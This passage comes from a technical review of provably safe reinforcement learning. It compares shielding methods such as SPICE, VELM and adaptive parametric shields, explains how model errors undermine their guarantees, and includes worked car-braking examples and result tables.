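The MPS result shows why violations are worth counting even when a method has a proof. MPS is meant to be provably safe, yet about 220 of its 10,000 vehicle episodes were unsafe, and in the worst one the vehicle was 0.67 metres outside its lane. Yun and colleagues connect this with the test conditions, in which the controller holds each action fixed until its next decision. If the theorem is correct, either one of its assumptions failed here or the code contained an error. Reporting only interventions would not have revealed the problem.

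SAC with a high penalty has no safety proof, but its record on the vehicle task was as clean as PS2-RL's. On the quadrotor task, it exceeded the height ceiling in about 10 of 10,000 episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. Such violations would be acceptable for many purposes, but the clean record on the vehicle task did not predict them.

All these figures come from tests after training. The PS2-RL guarantee does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so it also covers the second phase of training. It does not cover the first phase, in which the backup policy learns partly from runs that end in unsafe states. That phase has to take place in simulation.

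The agent depends on the projection layer, as in Gadipudi and colleagues' experiment with colliding robots. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from trained quadrotor agents, no episode was safe. Adding the layer only after training made every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when it was present throughout.

On one graphics processor, the quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes to train and the task policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of constraints, from 110 to 312, but every test episode was still safe. Training time for the task policy increased by only 13% and decision time by 32%.

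Yun and colleagues write that earlier provably safe methods struggle at ten dimensions. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists five earlier methods tested on quadrotors in three dimensions, so the system's size is less new than this suggests. The more notable result is that the quadrotor performs a fast manoeuvre close to the limit without a precomputed invariant.

The guarantee relies on more restrictive assumptions than REVEL's. It requires a known deterministic model, so it does not account for wind or other disturbances, and every episode must start inside the invariant. The program checks the backup run only at a finite number of moments, so safety between them depends on sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough controller.

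### Few tests on physical machines

REVEL, SPICE, DMPS, PS2-RL and the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues all ran in simulation. Yun and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. Krasowski and colleagues' survey, which extends to 2023, covers 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning and marks at most six as including physical experiments. One used a small F1TENTH racing car. The survey's mark doesn't distinguish between training on a machine and testing a policy already trained in simulation, so even fewer may have explored safely on real hardware.

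The best method could also be different on real hardware. According to the survey, Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that, under real-world uncertainty, replacing an unsafe action with the one that leads furthest from danger is better than replacing it with the nearest safe action, which is called projection. Projection leaves the system at the edge of what the model permits, where a small model error can cause a violation.

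## What happens when the model is wrong or learned

A modest model error can make the car crash. Suppose the real brakes give only 80% of the deceleration in the model, so full braking lowers the speed by 0.08 a step instead of 0.1. At x = 9.44 with v = 1, the car is in φ, because the modelled stopping distance is 0.55 and it should stop at 9.99. The proof is correct for the modelled brakes, but the real car needs about 0.68 and would stop near x = 10.12. It reaches the wall on the eighth step at a speed of 0.44.

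The network that always accelerates now crashes too. As before, the monitor lets it accelerate for 31 steps, to x = 4.65 and v = 3.1. The shield then brakes at every step, but the car still hits the wall at step 56 with a speed of 1.1. A model monitor like Fulton and Platzer's would detect the error after the first braking step, when the speed is 3.02 and the equations predict 3.00. That is too late, because with weak brakes the car needs a distance of 6.16 to stop from x = 4.65, which would take it past the wall.

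If someone makes the repair beforehand by letting P# allow any braking strength between 80% and 100%, the proof covers the real car, and the monitor ends the acceleration only slightly earlier, after 29 steps instead of 31.

### How a model can miss reality

P# can be wrong in other ways. If commands take effect one step late, a coasting car at x = 9.44 with v = 1 moves another 0.1 before it starts to slow down, and ends up at 10.09 even with perfect brakes. A sensor error larger than the monitor's margin makes the calculation start from the wrong state. The model can also omit an object, and a proof about one car and one wall doesn't cover a second car that pulls out between them.

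The list of unsafe states can be wrong even when P# is perfect. Suppose x is the position of the car's centre, and the front bumper is 2 units ahead of it. The car then hits the wall at x = 8, although the list treats every state short of x = 10 as safe. Checking the equations against recorded driving wouldn't reveal the error, because the car moves exactly as predicted until the impact.

Engineers can look for errors in P# with a conformance test, which checks, for each recorded step from s to s' under action a, that s' lies in P#(s, a). A single step outside this set refutes the model, but a test without failures is only statistical evidence for it. Even if 1,000 independent steps all pass, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a 200-step episode has only about a 55% chance of staying inside the model throughout.

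The recorded steps also have to resemble the ones the shield will rely on. For example, a test in which the car never brakes can't detect weak brakes. This resemblance is hard to ensure for a learning agent, which keeps reaching new states as its policy changes. REVEL keeps the same hand-built model throughout training, so someone has to settle these questions before the first episode.

### SPICE: looking a few steps ahead in a learned model

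SPICE needs no hand-built model. Anderson and colleagues first let a random, unprotected policy act, then fit a model to the recorded steps. From then on, a shield based on this model checks every action. SPICE updates the model after every 10 real episodes and trains the policy on simulated ones. The shield works as follows:

1. Approximate the learned model near the current state and proposed action by a linear model, with an error of at most ε in each variable.
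2. Start from the requirement that the next few states be safe, and work backwards. Replace each future state by its linear expression and assume the worst possible error. This leaves inequalities that involve only the planned actions.
3. Find a sequence of actions that satisfies the inequalities and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Execute the first action, then repeat at the next step.

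The result of step 2 is a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the inputs that guarantees the required output. The paper's example is a car with a speed limit of 1, a current speed of 0.9 and gusts that change its speed by up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead, the inequalities are

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, the shield lowers it to 0.9 and plans a₁ = −0.1 to stay within the limit. (The paper gives 0.8, which is right only if the second action can't be negative.)

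In the experiments, the shield looked five steps ahead. Anderson and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the symbolic shield with a neural network trained to predict an action's long-term danger. The table compares violations during training on six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Neural safety predictor | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mountain-car | 2,389 | 6 |
| obstacle | 124 | 2 |
| acc | 137 | 286 |
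| car-racing | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| obstacle2 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| pendulum | 2,610 | 1,211 |

SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average. This figure comes from a geometric mean of ratios, and much of it is due to two tasks, mountain-car and obstacle, where CPO had over 350 times as many violations as SPICE. In total across all ten tasks, SPICE had 66% fewer violations.

The short horizon is one reason for the remaining violations, and it can cause a collision even with a perfect model. Suppose the car's network always accelerates, and the shield checks only that some sequence of actions keeps the car off the wall for five more steps. The shield accepts full acceleration 41 times, which brings the car to x = 8.2 with v = 4.1. From there, even full braking takes the car to 10.15 on the fifth step, so the shield finds no safe sequence, but the collision has been unavoidable since step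 32.

A longer horizon would help, but model errors grow with it. If the error in predicted speed can grow by 0.01 at each step, the error in position can reach 0.01 after five steps and about 0.47 after 31, the number of steps the car needs to stop from v = 3.1. In Anderson and colleagues' tests, very long horizons increased violations on several tasks, including acc and mountain-car. The error bounds became so wide that the inequalities sometimes had no solution, and SPICE then switched to a simple backup controller that can't always guarantee safety.

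SPICE's regret bound is REVEL's with two added terms, and its proof has the same gap. One term accounts for the learned model's error, and the other for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being trained.

### VELM: proofs for a whole episode

VELM, a 2024 method, extends the safety check from a few steps to the whole episode. It relies on the fact that the motion of many machines follows fairly short equations. VELM uses symbolic regression, in which a search program combines arithmetic, powers, sines and cosines into formulas that fit the recorded steps. It then chooses an error bound ε large enough that every recorded step lies within ε of the formula's prediction. The formula and the bound together serve as a learned P#.

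Verifying the neural policy on this model would still be too hard, so VELM builds a simpler controller that imitates it:

a = Kₜs + bₜ

The coefficients Kₜ and bₜ can differ at every step t, which lets a linear rule follow the network quite closely. For an episode of H steps, Taylor models enclose the states that this controller can reach at each step in sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H. The program measures how much any of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce both the overlap and the difference from the network's actions. The verifier provides no derivatives, so the program tries small random changes, as Zhu and colleagues' method does.

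The finished sets work like the chain φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_T. At step t, the shield accepts the network's action if all possible next states lie in one of the sets from S₀ to Sₜ₊₁. An earlier set also works because its proof covers more steps than the episode has left. If the shield rejects the action, the linear controller takes over.

On ten simulated tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and nearly none after the first policy. In a cart-pole task, its shield intervened on 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE, whose linear approximation fits the task's nonlinear dynamics poorly. VELM's return was close to or better than unshielded SAC's on every task except a seven-variable model of a molecular network, where the shield intervened on 49% of steps. Building shields took about 28% of VELM's running time, compared with 87% of REVEL's, and learning models took about 9%.

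VELM's first policy has no protection, because there is no model yet. The experiments also suit the method, since simulators usually run on the kind of equations that symbolic regression looks for. A real car with tyre slip and worn brakes may fit a short formula less well. VELM runs a conformance test during training and refits the model whenever a new step falls outside the predicted range, but the test detects an error only after the agent has acted on it.

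### Errors that add up over time

SPICE and VELM have almost the same safety theorem. Suppose that on each step, whatever the state, action and earlier history, the real outcome falls outside the model's error bound with a probability of at most δ. While every outcome stays inside, the shield's proof applies and the system is safe. The first outcome is inside with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If it is, the second is inside with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and so on. Therefore

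probability of staying safe for t steps ≥ (1 − δ)ᵗ

With δ = 0.001, the guarantee is 99.5% for five steps and about 82% for 200. It is practically zero for a training run of 100,000 steps, where a 99% guarantee would need a δ of about one in ten million.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since a bad prediction far from the wall does no harm. But δ must hold for every state and action, including those with no data nearby, which is hard to check. SPICE's theorem also covers only the steps within its horizon, and only if the shield's inequalities have a solution at every step. They no longer have one for the car at x = 8.2 with v = 4.1.

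To use the theorem, a designer has to work out how small δ must be. If the system should stay safe for H steps with a probability of at least 1 − η, solving (1 − δ)ᴴ ≥ 1 − η gives

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^(1/H)

For small η, this is roughly η/H, so a 99% guarantee for five steps requires a δ of about 0.002. The SPICE paper prints a different condition, δ < 1 − (1 − η)/exp(H − 1), which would allow a δ of up to 0.98 here. With a model that poor, the theorem guarantees only about a two-in-a-billion probability of staying safe for five steps. The VELM paper has the same formula with H in place of H − 1, which allows an even larger δ. The theorems don't depend on these formulas, but a designer who relied on the formulas would accept a useless model.

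### Known equations with unknown numbers

For future work, Anderson and colleagues suggest protecting the first policy by starting with a cautious model and refining it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* does this for systems whose equations are known except for certain quantities. In one example, an agent commands an acceleration u for a train, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + b, where θ and b are fixed but unknown. A person proves the shield safe once, with bounds on θ and b as parameters. If θ is at least θ_min and b is at most b_max, commanding the strongest braking, u = −B, slows the train at a rate of at least θ_min·B − b_max. The shield calculates stopping distances from this rate. As measurements tighten the bounds, the shield permits more actions without a new proof.

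The car with weak brakes has θ = 0.8 and b = 0. Suppose its designers know b but know only that θ is at least 0.5. The monitor must then allow a stopping distance of 1.05 from v = 1. Suppose the car then measures its acceleration under the commands 0.5 and −0.5, each time with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.01. The difference between the two readings estimates θ with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Subtracting 0.067 from the estimate gives a lower bound on θ that is wrong once in a million cases. Averaging 100 such pairs reduces the margin to 0.0067. If the average is 0.8, the monitor can use θ_min = 0.793, and the stopping distance falls to 0.68.

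Each inference of this kind uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designers will tolerate. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay in force but no longer change. The paper proves that with a budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts. This is a considerable advantage over (1 − δ)ᵗ, which falls with every step, because the risk comes only from a limited number of inferences and doesn't grow as the car keeps driving with the same bounds.

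To keep the statistics valid, the agent must choose which measurements to use without seeing their values and must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. If it could see the values, it could keep only the favourable ones.

The theorem assumes that the equations are right for some true values of the unknowns, that the initial bounds contain those values, and that the measurement errors follow the stated distribution. If the brakes fade as they heat up, θ is not a fixed number and this proof no longer applies. The method can handle some varying quantities, such as the slope of a railway line, if the designers can bound how quickly those quantities change.

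Neither the adaptive shield nor a version with its inference switched off allowed any crashes in simulation. The table gives the average return in each case study and the crashes of an unshielded agent during training.

| Case study | Unshielded return | Adaptive shield | Without inference | Unshielded crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on a fixed hilly route | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
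| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smoother tracks, noisier sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Adapting the bounds recovered most of the performance lost to the cautious model. The river task shows that the method can also handle an incomplete list of unsafe states if the designers know what is missing. The robot has to cross the river at night without knowing where the bridge is. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Without inference, the shield could never identify a safe place to cross, so the robot never got across.

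### Gaussian processes and conformal prediction

Without trusted equations, a safety guarantee usually becomes statistical and may not apply from the start. For finite systems, *RECREG* guarantees the required level of safety from the beginning of training if the transition probabilities are known, but gives only a statistical guarantee if it has to estimate them from data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuous systems. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance, with a larger variance where data are scarce. As in model predictive shielding, the shield checks before each action whether the backup controller could still recover, here within N steps. It encloses the likely states at each step in an ellipsoid and accepts the action if no ellipsoid contains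 unsafe states and the last one lies inside a known invariant of the backup controller.

If each check is wrong with probability at most εₜ, the probability of a violation during an episode is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the episode is safe with probability at least 90%. The theorem assumes that a backup controller and its invariant are already available, which requires considerable knowledge of a system whose dynamics are supposed to be unknown. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the predicted states are approximately normally distributed.

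The paper's tests cast some doubt on the last assumption. On the obstacle tasks, the predicted states failed a test for normality at more than half of the steps shown. The deviations were small, but the main experiments used an εₜ of 1 in 100,000, which depends on the far tail of the distribution. The tests drew 5,000 samples per step, far too few to examine that tail.

The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires, because the paper sizes them with a formula for a single variable. With four state variables and an εₜ of 1 in 100,000, about 1 outcome in 900 falls outside the ellipsoid. The error matters less than this suggests, because the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at a given step is still at most 1 in 100,000. But a check covers several boundaries over N steps, so these chances add up.

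By the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The guarantee did not prevent violations early in training, when the model had too little data. On the most complex task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps.

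*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does not assume any particular distribution. It uses conformal prediction, which sets error bounds by testing a learned model on data kept out of its training. Suppose the model is tested on 999 steps from this data. The error on the next step then has a probability of at least 99% of being no larger than the 990th smallest of the 999 errors. This holds for any model and any dynamics, provided the new step comes from the same source as the others.

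A safety proof needs error bounds that hold at every step of an episode. Ma and colleagues score each whole trajectory by the largest of its weighted errors, so that one bound covers all its steps. Dividing the permitted failure probability equally among the steps would also be valid, but wasteful. For a 99% guarantee over 200 steps, each step would need a bound that fails at most once in 20,000 cases, and calibrating it would take at least 19,999 held-out steps. Once the bounds are set, reachability analysis checks whether every state within them is safe. Training rewards policies for which this check succeeds over more steps. In seven simulated settings, including cart-pole, lane following and drone control, they report the strongest provable guarantees of the methods compared, with a high average reward.

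The 99% is an average over all the situations that occur, so the bounds could fail much more often in rare states, such as those near the wall. Changing the policy also changes which states the system visits, so old calibration data may no longer be valid. This is a serious difficulty for exploration, because collecting fresh data means running the new policy before it has a guarantee.
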